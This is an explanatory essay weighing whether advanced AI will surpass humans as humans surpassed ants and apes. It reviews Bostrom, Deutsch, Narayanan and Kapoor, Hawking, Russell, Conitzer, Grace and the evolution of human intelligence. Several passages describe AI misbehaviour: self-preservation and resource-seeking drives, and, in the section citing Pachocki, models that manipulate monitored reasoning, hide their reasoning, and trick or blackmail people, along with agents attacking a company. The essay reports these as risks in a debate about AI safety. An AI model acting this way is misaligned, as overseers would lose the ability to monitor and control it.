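# Will advanced AI leave humans behind as humans left animals behind?

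## The two positions and the terms they use

Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical future AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every cognitive field. People who expect such a system often say the gap between it and humans will be roughly like the gap between humans and chimpanzees, dogs or ants, and may keep growing. Their critics reply that this comparison requires a fixed human level for the machine to exceed, and that none exists because people keep extending what they can understand and do. Which side is right matters for whether people could stay in control of advanced AI and what would be left for them to contribute.

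The first claim, the animal comparison, has two parts. One is that AI will outperform humans across nearly all cognitive work by a margin like the one between humans and other animals. The other is that this margin may keep growing, since an AI that can do AI research can help build its successor. Someone could accept that the margin will be this large but doubt that it will keep growing.

The second claim, open-ended human capability, is that what people can understand or do has no fixed limit, because knowledge and tools, including AI, keep extending it. This claim concerns limits and leaves open how fast human capability grows. People could keep becoming more capable and still fall further behind AI, just as a savings account can grow forever while falling further behind one with a higher interest rate. The two claims are therefore compatible as they stand. The conflict comes from what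 each side adds to them, especially the often unstated choice of whether to compare AI with a person working alone or with a person using AI.

### Butler on both sides

Both positions go back to the English writer Samuel Butler. In June 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, Butler sent a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He described machines as a new kingdom of life, in which usefulness to people plays the role that natural selection plays among plants and animals. He wrote that people were building their own successor as master of the earth, and that man would eventually be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man".

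Butler thought this domesticated life might be comfortable. The machines would need people to feed, repair and build them, so they would have reason to treat their servants well. He saw that this protection could end if machines became able to reproduce without human help. He noted that machines were already used to make other machines, but he thought fully independent reproduction was very remote. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine.

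Two years later Butler took the other side. In *Lucubratio Ebria*, printed in The Press on 29 July 1865, he called it a mistake to "animalise" machines and treated them as limbs that people add to their own bodies. In his account, a stick becomes a lever, a pocket-book holds a man's memory, and a railway train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. He wrote that without such limbs man would long ago have reached the limit of his possibilities and would be as fixed as the ants and bees. He also noticed that some people have far more of these limbs than others, and he considered someone who can afford a steamer to England a more highly organised being than someone who can't. This inequality still complicates his position, because only people who have the tools gain the capabilities that come from them.

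Butler may not have meant the first letter very seriously. By 1872 he had worked the idea into his novel *Erewhon*, and in a letter to Charles Darwin, *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, he called the theory "obviously absurd". He said he had first developed it for fun, and had put it in the novel to show how easily a little ingenuity can make an absurd proposition plausible.

Later writers made the argument seriously. In a 1951 talk, Alan Turing cited *Erewhon* when he said that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so the gap between machines and people would grow. Most of the position's current terms come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In April 2025 a forecasting group, the AI Futures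 Project, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress then accelerates sharply.

### Three ways to be superintelligent

Bostrom distinguishes three forms, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his book, summarises with their supposed advantages.

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. It might read and check a year's output of a scientific journal in a few minutes.
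- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many general fields, vastly outstrips that of any cognitive system that exists today. An example would be a million copies of a competent AI engineer that divide up the design of an aircraft and fit the parts back together.
- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans simply can't do in practice. It might discover and use a theory that no person could learn, much as no dog can learn algebra.

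The animal comparison depends mostly on quality. A dog given a thousand times as long to think still wouldn't solve an equation, so a difference in speed alone would be a poor match for the gap between species. Speed is the easier form to defend, however. In his case for digital minds, Bostrom cites components about ten million times faster than neurons, signals about two million times faster than those in the brain, and software that people can copy and edit at will. The speed figures only compare parts, and how fast a whole artificial mind would think also depends on how many steps it needs.

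Bostrom distinguishes the direct reach of the three forms from their indirect reach. Their direct reach differs because each form is better suited to some tasks than to others. But any of them could in time create the other two, so he takes their indirect reach to be the same. On this view, a very fast researcher of ordinary quality could eventually build something of higher quality. Anyone who grants that AI will be fast and numerous but denies that it will be better in kind therefore has to explain why such AI couldn't build something that is.

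### Two grounds for an open-ended human capability

The physicist David Deutsch holds the second position because he thinks humans are universal explainers, meaning minds that can in principle understand anything that can be explained. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) addressed the worry that humans would be to artificial general intelligence as insects are to humans. He answered that the two could differ only in speed and memory, and that technology can equalise both. He had already argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* that progress has no necessary end, in a passage reproduced by The Marginalian (2011). He expects that a true artificial general intelligence would be a person, with the same rights as any other, and therefore not a higher kind of thing. In Bostrom's terms, he accepts the speed form of superintelligence, at least for a while, but rejects the quality form.

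Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue instead that people are powerful because of their technology, and that AI is part of that technology. They published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. Electricity and the internet also count as "normal" in their sense, so the word is less dismissive than it sounds. Their argument doesn't need a theory of what minds can understand, and Deutsch's doesn't need a theory of how fast economies adopt inventions, so either could fail without affecting the other.

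### Intelligence, capability and power

Much of the disagreement between these writers and their opponents is about three words. The first, intelligence, has no agreed definition. A common one, proposed by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter in 2007, is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Most people who make the animal comparison probably mean something close to that. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody has defined intelligence well enough to compare species, let alone rank them on a single scale, and they would rather drop the word.

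Capability is a narrower term for how well an agent, with whatever tools it has, performs a stated task. A scanner gives a radiologist very different capabilities without changing their brain. Power is the ability to change one's environment. A chess program has superhuman capability at chess but almost no power, while a person of average intelligence who commands an army has a great deal of power.

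Narayanan and Kapoor describe the fear of superintelligence as a two-step argument in which increasing capabilities give AI systems more and more power, and that power leads to a loss of human control. They agree that capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, but they dispute that power must follow. They think people can prevent that step by limiting what capable systems may do. Those who fear superintelligence are pessimistic about preventing it and focus on making sure that powerful systems don't act against human interests.

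This makes their position narrower than it first appears. They say that no useful sense of "intelligence" makes AI more intelligent than people acting with AI's help, but they don't predict that AI will stall. They concede that chess is an exception, because calculating speed decides the game and a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine, but they expect few real-world tasks to resemble it. They argue that in many other tasks trained humans are already close to the limit of possible accuracy, because most of the remaining error is irreducible, meaning that it comes from chance and no forecaster could eliminate it.

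### The exchange with Scott Alexander

Later in 2025, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, one of the *AI 2027* team, wrote the AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which disputed six of the other side's theses. On intelligence, he argued that a quantity can be hard to define in close cases but still obvious in extreme ones. No one can settle whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, for example, but Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew. He also argued that there is no "human level" in forecasting or in anything else, because exceptional people surpass the previous best, others surpass them, and better methods then improve the whole field. He saw no reason to think that the current record is the limit of what is possible.

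Narayanan and Kapoor answered in September 2025, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They declined to reply point by point because they thought Alexander had mostly talked past them. He had presented the fact that human performance isn't fixed as a refutation, but they protested that it was central to their own thesis. They had never meant that evolution on the savannah set the limit on human performance. They argued that better data and training improve human forecasting, and that some of that training may come from AI, so advances in AI can improve human performance as well as AI performance.

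Both sides insist that the human record moves. Alexander infers that an AI could go well past it. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that the record will move along with the AI, because the people setting it will be using AI. Their complaint about being misread seems fair. Alexander could still ask how much of the joint result the person accounts for when the tool improves faster than the person using it.

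The two sides also disagree about which of their differences matters most. Alexander thinks it is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. He expects this to overwhelm any calculation based on current systems. Narayanan and Kapoor think the limits that matter most lie outside the AI system, in the slow work of building and deploying products, where a better technical design doesn't help.

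By November 2025 the two camps agreed on a fair amount. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) is a joint statement by Kapoor, Narayanan and three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*. It uses "strong AGI" for systems that learn, adapt and act on their own at least as well as top humans. All five agreed that AI is broadly a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, but that nothing about the result would be normal if it arrived and came into use within a decade. The three *AI 2027* signatories gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. Alexander did not sign the statement, but Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, his list of forecasts, includes Narayanan and Kapoor's view among the reasons to allow for dates past 2045.

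### Measuring AI's progress

Researchers often track AI with benchmarks, which are sets of problems with fixed scoring rules. A benchmark is saturated once AI systems match or beat human experts on all of its tasks. In November 2025, the joint statement in Asterisk allowed that every capability benchmark in the technical reports on GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 could be saturated by 2027 or 2028. Those include Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions to answer, and SWE-Bench, a set of software problems to fix. The statement allowed that even ARC-AGI-3 could be saturated by then, and that a single system might do all of this without separate tuning for each task.

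High benchmark scores are therefore less useful for choosing between the positions than they might seem, because both camps expected them. The camps disagree about how large the gap is between scoring well on a benchmark and doing useful work. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is large. They point out that GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth on the bar exam, and that this revealed little about whether it could practise law, because the exam rewards recall and the hard parts of legal work have no answer key. Their opponents agree that there is a gap but think it is smaller, and they give more weight to tests built from AI research tasks.

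A high average can also hide poor reliability. None of the five authors would have been very surprised if AI systems in late 2029 still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website. Saturation is also measured against a human expert, while Narayanan and Kapoor care about how AI compares with a person working with AI.

Economic figures come closer to measuring use, and through the spring of 2026 they looked ordinary. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) noted that three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, GDP growth was average, unemployment was under 5 percent, and employment and wages were still rising for radiologists, whose jobs had recently seemed vulnerable. He thought this fit the normal-technology view so far. But firms adopt new tools slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor themselves stress, so labour statistics would look ordinary for some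 years whether or not the systems were about to leave people behind.

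## What the comparison with ants and apes claims

Writers use the animal comparison to support at least four conclusions: a superintelligent AI might destroy people out of indifference, people might be unable to tell it what they want, they might be unable to control it, and it might have no use for them. These conclusions rest on different premises, so an objection that defeats one may not defeat the others.

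### Indifference: Hawking's anthill

The best-known argument that AI could harm humans through indifference comes from the physicist Stephen Hawking, in answers to Reddit users reprinted in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015). A teacher had complained that the media made Hawking sound as if he believed in "evil AI". Hawking agreed, and said that the real risk was competence rather than malice. He gave the example of someone in charge of a hydroelectric project, who probably doesn't hate ants but will drown them if there is an anthill in the area to be flooded. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis had earlier used ants in a similar way in his warnings about the godlike machines he called artilects.

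The argument has three premises: a superintelligent AI will be extremely good at achieving its goals, those goals won't include our welfare, and achieving them will use up or change things we depend on. It follows that the AI will harm us as a side effect. Hawking defended the premise about resources when a biologist objected that living things compete only because evolution selected them for reproduction. He granted that a designed AI could in principle have any goals. But he argued, following the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, that surviving and having more resources help a system reach almost any goal, so a very intelligent AI would probably try to survive and gain resources.

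None of these premises requires a gap as wide as the one between humans and ants. Dam builders have flooded villages whose residents were as intelligent as the engineers. It was enough that the builders had the power to go ahead and too little reason to stop. The argument would therefore also apply to an AI only somewhat more capable than people, provided it had enough power. Its weakest point is the premise about goals. Hawking did expect a huge gap, and said that machine intelligence might one day exceed ours by more than ours exceeds that of snails. But the anthill argument doesn't need that prediction, which depends on AI improving itself.

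### Loss of control: gorillas and babies

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, called the argument about control the "gorilla problem" in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. As an essay in the *Taipei Times* (2024) retells it, the ancestors of modern gorillas gave rise by chance, about 10 million years ago, to the lineage that became human. The two species still share almost 98 percent of their genes, but humans developed much bigger brains and came to dominate the world. The fate of gorillas now depends mostly on what humans do. If the more intelligent species decides the fate of the less intelligent one, and AI becomes more intelligent than we are, our fate will depend on what AI does.

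Gorillas suit this argument better than ants, because a fairly small biological difference between gorillas and humans had large consequences. The argument assumes that individual intelligence produced human dominance, which is doubtful because tools and shared knowledge may explain much of it.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, bases the argument on how rarely less intelligent things control more intelligent ones. In the *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* on the Nobel Prize website, he says the only good example he knows is a baby controlling its mother. He considers even that example weak, because the two differ little in intelligence and the baby's control took a lot of evolution to develop.

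This is thin evidence for a prediction about AI, since the less intelligent party didn't design the more intelligent one in any of the familiar cases. Hinton doesn't claim that it settles the matter. In the same interview he calls people crazy if they are sure either that AI will take over or that everything will be fine. By December 2025 he had turned his exception into a proposal. Zhao (2025) reports him saying that the safest path is to design superintelligent systems to care about people as a mother cares for her infant. This would protect people but give them little control in the ordinary sense, much as a baby can get its mother to feed it but has no say in where the family lives.

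### Incomprehension: Conitzer's ants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a chapter for a 2026 collection on the ethics of AI, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer considers whether we could instruct a superintelligence. He assumes that a superintelligent AI will probably have options that no human has thought of and that fit our concepts badly. Because we can only give instructions in the concepts we have, he argues, our instructions will either rule those options out or apply to them in ways we never intended.

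Conitzer can't give a direct example, since any option he could describe would be one that a human had thought of. So he imagines that ants have somehow succeeded in getting humans to do what ants want, as ants understand it, and writes seven short memoirs by those humans. He assumes that the ants' brains stay as they are, which in our case would mean that humans don't merge with machines.

The ants could have asked for things they already dealt with, such as bridges and protection from predators. In the opening memoir, the humans build bridges for their colony and take deep satisfaction in spearing anteaters. But they never develop science, because no ant could have asked for it, and they don't know what to do when a disease arrives.

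The next humans have more freedom and a reward for killing anteaters. They breed anteaters on vast farms, release them beside the colonies and spear them, usually before they have eaten many ants. The ants couldn't have foreseen the farms, and nobody could explain the farms to them afterwards. This differs from the usual stories about badly specified goals, such as an AI that turns everything into paperclips, in which a careful person could have seen the problem coming.

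Three more memoirs add restrictions to prevent such surprises, and in each of them a fungus attacks the colonies.

- The humans may study the world in their spare time but may only act as before. They identify the fungus and do nothing about it.
- The humans may only pass on information. They manage to tell the ants where food and predators are, but they can't explain infectious disease. Conitzer compares this to proposals for an AI that only answers questions.
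- The humans may act on their own theories, but only in ways that ants would recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony, but an antifungal treatment is off-limits, and eventually many colonies collapse.

The last two memoirs remove most of the restrictions. In one, the ant hill is sacred and everything else is open to change, so humans fill Mars with laboratories and expand across the galaxy to keep the ants safe. The ants stay on Earth, although they might have liked to live on other planets in slightly different hills. In the other, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that this question has an answer, because an ant that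 understood spaceflight would be a very different creature. If the Council instead maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be following its own view of what is good for ants.

Conitzer infers that no familiar way of directing an AI gives a satisfactory result if the AI is as far beyond us as we are beyond ants. But only the anteater farms leave the ants clearly worse off than they would be without humans. In the fungus stories, the humans help less than they could have. The memoirs therefore give more reason to think we would have to give up either some control or much of the benefit than to think that instructing a superintelligence must end in disaster. Conitzer allows that we might settle for less than everything we could get from the universe, as long as we admit it.

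He also suspects that many alignment researchers, who try to make AI act as people intend, are imagining a more limited AI. It might be far better than people at engineering but worse in other ways, or it might imitate people very well with little understanding. Either could be dangerous enough to justify their work. He finds it less plausible that AI would be only slightly beyond us, at a level that talented people could just about reach after a lifetime of study. He gives some weight to the reply that language and culture extend human understanding, but he thinks it works only if nothing important is permanently beyond us. He isn't confident of that, because physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century.

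Conitzer suggests that the full-strength version of the problem may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that a really good solution would require solving every other problem in philosophy. For example, if there are objective moral truths, a superintelligence might discover them without our guidance, and leaving decisions to it would be less frightening. He doesn't conclude that the problem is hopeless, since computer scientists often find good enough solutions to problems they don't expect to solve efficiently in full.

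### Uselessness: Grace's reply about trade

People sometimes suggest that an advanced AI would trade with humans rather than kill them. A common reply is that we don't trade with ants. The reply implies that no one trades with a being that has nothing valuable to offer, that the powerful can take whatever the weak have, and that humans would be in the ants' position. In *We don't trade with ants*, Katja Grace (2023), a researcher at AI Impacts, argues that this reasoning is wrong about ants.

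Ants could do plenty of work that people would pay for. They could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, deliver glue to cracks, dig tunnels for cables and pipes, check foundations for rot, and chase other insects off crops. Farmers have used ants for pest control since about the year 400. People can't take most of this labour by force, which would only let them kill the ants and take their dirt and a few crumbs.

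Grace also estimates what it would cost to hire ants. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a colony of a million needs 2 kilograms of food a day, which costs about $3 if the ants accept sugar. She raises this to $5 to tempt them away from foraging. She bases their output on a colony of meat ants that strips a 1.5-kilogram carcass in three weeks, or about 70 grams a day. She guesses that a small cafeteria drops about 50 grams of crumbs a day, so the colony could keep its floor clean for $5 a day. The saving is doubtful, because at the $35 an hour she gives for light cleaning, $5 buys more than eight minutes of a human cleaner, and a small floor may not need much longer. But ants have little advantage at this job, and her case is stronger for pipes and skyscrapers, where a person would need far more time or equipment.

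According to Grace, the main obstacle to trade with ants is communication. People can't tell ants which jobs they want done or that they would pay for the work. Ants may also lack the concepts needed to make a deal, or the memory to keep a promise made five minutes ago. Even a simple message would be enough to start trading. If ants could understand that leaving the house would earn them a plate of honey in the garden, both sides would gain.

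This obstacle won't exist between people and AI, because AI can already talk to us. Grace considers the objection that an advanced AI's concepts might be so far beyond ours that it would regard us as unable to communicate. She replies that two parties can trade without sharing all of the cleverer one's concepts, and that telling ants "go over there and we won't kill you" would achieve a lot. That example is closer to a threat than to a trade. Communication would let a much stronger party coerce people with threats as well as trade with them.

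Grace also concedes that we may eventually be less useful to AI than ants would be to us if they could talk. Ants can do many things that humans can't, but AI will probably be able to do everything that humans do at some point. AI might then go on trading with ants for longer than with us. But she denies that this has to happen as soon as AI becomes very powerful.

### The comparison in 2026

In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (February 2026), the economics writer Noah Smith made the argument about control by comparing his pet rabbit to a tiger. The rabbit had bitten his finger by accident. A tiger would have killed him, he wrote, which is why people mostly keep pets that are smaller and weaker than themselves. People had never needed to apply this rule to intelligence, because humans had always been the most intelligent beings on the planet. He thought that this would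 end within a couple of years, or perhaps already had, and that we would spend the rest of our lives "sleeping next to a tiger".

Smith acknowledged that intelligence has no single undisputed measure and that AI doesn't think as people do. He thought this mattered little, since a submarine travels faster than any fish without swimming like one. People keep tigers in zoos because human intelligence and tools make up for being weaker. So his warning depends on AI surpassing people in whatever lets people control stronger animals, and tools and organisation may contribute as much to that control as intelligence does.

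Smith seems to prefer a comparison between human societies to one with animals. According to Huxiu's *迎接被深度“去权”的未来* (2026), a Chinese article that retells his essay, he considers the arrival of European settlers in North America the best historical parallel, and he stresses that the two sides differed in their whole systems rather than in individual intelligence. The Europeans had writing, corporations, shipbuilding and bureaucracies. Native Americans quickly learned to use guns and horses but still lost control of their collective future, although millions of their descendants live in North America today.

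The case of Native Americans is harder for optimists than that of ants or gorillas, because Native Americans could talk to the newcomers, trade with them and adopt their tools, and none of it was enough to protect them. The case also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that power comes from technology and institutions rather than from superior minds, though Smith draws a much gloomier conclusion than they do. But the settlers had aims of their own, so the parallel still depends on AI systems having aims that conflict with ours.

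In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), warned in *An Alien Mind* of people being left behind by "an alien intellect exceeding our own". His essay doesn't mention ants or apes. He says that current methods produce intelligence that isn't directly comparable to human intelligence, and that an AI can become very useful or very dangerous by surpassing enough human abilities, without matching all of them. He therefore avoids the objection that species don't fit on one scale, but he also gives up the claim that AI will stand to us as we stand to some particular animal. Based on OpenAI's internal results, he expects progress to continue into recursive self-improvement.

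Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, used similar language on X on 22 November. According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". He didn't say how "smarter" would be measured, so "1000x" means little more than "much". He also rejected the idea that such systems are inevitable and that the only question left is how to build them safely.

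The occasion was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859. Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’* reports that Wang credited the proof to an "alien mind that we don't understand". The mathematician Levent Alpoge had announced two days earlier that he had found it with Anthropic's Claude, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*. The proof had passed several important computer checks, and independent mathematicians reportedly considered it almost certainly valid.

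### Where the analogy fails

Humans build AI, whereas ants and the ancestors of gorillas had no say in what humans would want. This weakens the arguments for indifference and loss of control, because developers can try to shape an AI's goals and can decide not to release it. Russell's own answer to the gorilla problem depends on this difference. According to the host of an Aventine interview with him, he wants developers to build in a basic uncertainty about what people want. A machine built this way has a reason to ask people what they want and to let them correct it.

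How much this helps depends on how well developers can control what they build. Pachocki writes that AI is "grown more than designed", and that the results of large training runs sometimes surprise OpenAI. Rewarding good behaviour works well in the average case but can fail in situations that training didn't cover. He cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents kept to a rule against manipulating people, but took other actions that went against the spirit of the values they had learned. People therefore have an advantage as builders that gorillas never had, but they can't yet rely on it. It doesn't solve the problem of incomprehension, because designers can't plan for options they can't conceive of. It also doesn't make people useful, although developers could try to build an AI that values people whether or not they are useful.

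Developers also train AI on an enormous amount of human writing, including what people have written about how they want to live. Conitzer's Council had only the ants' behaviour and a few crude signals to go on. This training data should make AI much better at guessing our wishes about things we understand. It helps less with options we have never considered, because no one has written down what they think of them.

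Understanding what people want is also different from caring about it, as con artists show, so the argument that AI could be indifferent to people still holds. Pachocki says that developers can use this training material to encourage good values, but that a model later trained enough on very hard objectives may learn to bend those values to reach its goal. Training on human writing also probably makes people less useful, because it is one of the main ways AI learns to do work that people would otherwise have to do.

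The ability to talk weakens the argument from incomprehension more than Conitzer's memoirs suggest. An AI can try to explain an option before acting on it, and people can ask questions. In the modest example of the Riemann proof, mathematicians could evaluate the proof even if nobody fully understood the system that helped produce it, whereas no ant could check a human's reasoning about a fungus. Some options may still be too complicated to explain, and forbidding the AI to act on those would bring back the restrictions under which Conitzer's colonies collapsed.

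Language also gives people a way to supervise AI. OpenAI mainly does this by monitoring the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but Pachocki reports that this is becoming less reliable. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other systems, they are getting better at manipulating it, and they can do more without writing their reasoning down. He also expects some agents to pursue their own objectives by bargaining with people, tricking them or blackmailing them, none of which would work on ants because they can't understand humans well enough.

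The ability to talk weakens the argument from uselessness the most, at least for now, because people can bargain with an AI while they can do things that it wants done and can't do more cheaply itself. Being able to talk wouldn't protect them once AI could do everything they do at lower cost, just as being able to follow commands didn't save horses from being replaced by engines.

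## Why humans pulled so far ahead of other animals

Russell's gorilla problem is based on the premise that people control the fate of gorillas because people are more intelligent. Researchers disagree about whether greater intelligence explains what happened after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees some 6 million years ago. Some think humans simply have more of the same brain machinery. Others think humans got ahead by learning from one another, so that knowledge accumulated over generations. A third group thinks our ancestors crossed an all-or-nothing threshold, such as language. More than one of these explanations could be true, but they lead to different expectations about AI.

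### More of the same machinery

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues count neurons by breaking brain tissue down into loose cell nuclei and counting the neurons' nuclei in a sample. They have found that the human brain is built much like any other primate's, only bigger. In *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (2014), they report that it has the mass they would expect for its number of neurons. But humans have about 86 billion neurons, according to *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*, compared with an estimated 28 billion in chimpanzees and 33 billion in gorillas. Herculano-Houzel suspects that other apes can't eat enough to fuel a larger brain, and that our ancestors escaped this limit, perhaps by cooking.

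A brain's total neuron count can be misleading, because it matters where the neurons are. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues counted 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times the human number (*The elephant brain in numbers*, 2014). But 97.5 percent of them were in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. The elephant's cerebral cortex, the part most involved in reasoning and planning, has only about 5.6 billion, while the usual figure for humans is 16 billion. The human figure is fairly rough. *The uniqueness of the human brain* (2024) lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion, and all three found that some people had about twice as many cortical neurons as others.

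Macaques have about 6.4 billion neurons, according to *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain*. Chimpanzees therefore have more than four times as many neurons as macaques, while humans have only about three times as many as chimpanzees. Yet macaques and chimpanzees live fairly similar lives, and only humans have built cities. If extra neurons made the difference, those that humans have beyond chimpanzees must have had a much bigger effect than those that chimpanzees have beyond macaques.

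Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) argue in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* that a genetic increase in this capacity is enough to account for everything distinctive about human thought, because memory, learning and attention feed into every other ability. They use "information capacity" to mean how much information a brain can store and pass between its systems in a given time.

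Some of the evidence comes from tasks that no species evolved to do. In one, the animal must learn that food is always under the odd one out of three wooden objects. Chimpanzees took 2,208 trials to choose correctly 90 percent of the time, and monkeys took 3,508. Cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800. Children aged three to five needed about 203 trials, and six-year-olds about 96. It's hard to see how a special instinct for language or social life would help much with this task. But the children could already talk, so the results don't measure raw capacity alone.

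Cantlon and Piantadosi also explain why a modest increase in how many items a mind can hold could lead to a new kind of thinking. Someone who can hold only three items might see AB or ABA, but could not notice that ABAB repeats. An analogy such as "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar" also has four parts. They tested this with a computer model that looks for short rules to describe sequences. For short sequences, the rule was generally no shorter than the sequence itself, so even an ideal learner would memorise them. Once the model could use more than four or five items, it began to find patterns it could extend to longer sequences.

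They cite a related result from the theory of computation. If a computer's memory grows more slowly than log(log(*n*)) as the length *n* of its input increases, it can recognise only regular languages, which are patterns that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can check. Such a machine can check that As and Bs alternate, but not that a string of As is followed by equally many Bs. Slightly more memory can therefore make a new class of problems solvable. This is suggestive, but the theorem concerns inputs of unlimited length, and we can't use it to work out how many neurons an ape would need. The cutoff in their own model also depends partly on which basic operations they gave it.

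A study of a young bonobo and a child, both trained from the age of three months to use a keyboard of symbols, might illustrate such a limit. Over nine months of testing, when both were about two, the child's utterances grew from an average of 1.91 meaningful units to 3.19, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15. The bonobo understood much more than it could produce, and could tell "put some water in the coke" from "put some coke in the water". It had more trouble with requests such as "give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly", which are grammatically simple but require remembering several things at once.

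### Building on what others know

Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard University, thinks people draw on a shared "cultural brain", and that human brilliance comes from communities and networks that pass on information across generations rather than from individual brainpower (*What Makes Humans Smart?*, Harvard Magazine, 2023). *What Makes Us Smart?* (2023), an academic paper he co-wrote, applies this to vaccines, deep-sea exploration and air travel, and rejects the idea that raw computing capacity was responsible.

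If Henrich is right, people should do badly when they lose access to what others know, even though their brains haven't changed. His 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success* collects cases where this happened. In 1861, the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died beside Cooper Creek in the Australian interior, where Aboriginal people lived well. They ate nardoo, a local fern, but hadn't learned the full process for making it safe, and it probably left them short of vitamin B1. Burke and Wills were intelligent and had a strong reason to solve the problem, but they couldn't work out in time what local people had learned from earlier generations.

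Whole groups can lose skills too. In the 1820s, an epidemic killed many of the older members of an isolated Inuit group in northwest Greenland. The survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks, bows or certain fishing spears, and went without them for about forty years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them the skills again.

Henrich explains such losses with a model in which learners try to copy the most skilled person they know. Most copies are a little worse than the original, but a few turn out better. A large group produces enough of these improvements to outweigh the worse copies, while a small group doesn't, and its more difficult skills decay. He applied the model to Tasmania. Rising seas cut it off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago, and its people came to use a much simpler set of tools than mainlanders did. That example is disputed, since Tasmanians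 may have had good reasons to give up some of their tools. The Greenland case is less ambiguous, because the survivors took up kayaks again as soon as someone could teach them.

How accurately people copy skills matters as much as how many people there are. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (Richard Ngo, 2020) cites work by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland on this point. If each generation has a 90 percent chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill lasts about ten generations on average. At 95 percent it lasts about twenty, and at 99 percent about a hundred. The expected number of generations is 1/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of a correct copy, so the same gain in accuracy adds more generations when accuracy is already high.

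*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) reports the best-known experiment on whether humans have special abilities for learning from others. Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 German two-and-a-half-year-olds, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tests were about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward or choosing the larger of two quantities. Others were about the social world, such as following someone's gaze or copying a demonstrated solution. The researchers argued that if humans just had more general intelligence, the children should have outperformed the apes by about the same amount in both areas.

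| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |

Herrmann and colleagues found that children did as well as chimpanzees on physical tasks and far better on social ones. The gap was widest in learning from a demonstration, the skill most important to cumulative culture. They concluded that humans have evolved special social skills, which children use to learn everything else, including mathematics.

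Humans designed and gave the tests, which could have put the apes at a disadvantage, although the researchers found no sign of this in earlier studies with the same social tasks. The children also did better than the apes on three physical tasks that involved working out causes. The researchers therefore allow that the special human skill might be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

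The ages also matter, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the test compared mostly grown or nearly grown apes with toddlers. Toddlers have most of their mental development ahead of them, and Cantlon and Piantadosi repeat an old observation that an ape can do anything a child can do until the child is about three. On their theory, it is no surprise that children of two and a half only tied with the apes on physical tasks. The toddlers' large lead on social tasks is harder for them to explain. They argue that learning by watching is unusually demanding because the learner has to keep up with someone else's pace. That might be right, but they acknowledge that few studies have compared learning alone with learning from others across species.

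I think the evidence supports a mixture of the two accounts. The bonobo grew up with extensive human teaching and still didn't learn to speak in sentences, so access to human culture isn't enough without a brain that can absorb it. Burke and Wills had human brains, but those weren't enough without the right cultural knowledge. Cooking may link the two causes, since people learn it from others and it may have provided the energy for larger brains.

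### Crossing a threshold

Other researchers credit a single new ability. Many linguists have proposed recursion, which lets a speaker put one sentence inside another, as in "Mary thinks that it is raining". Some of them trace it to a single mutation. David Deutsch proposes the ability to create explanations, which he thinks no other animal has.

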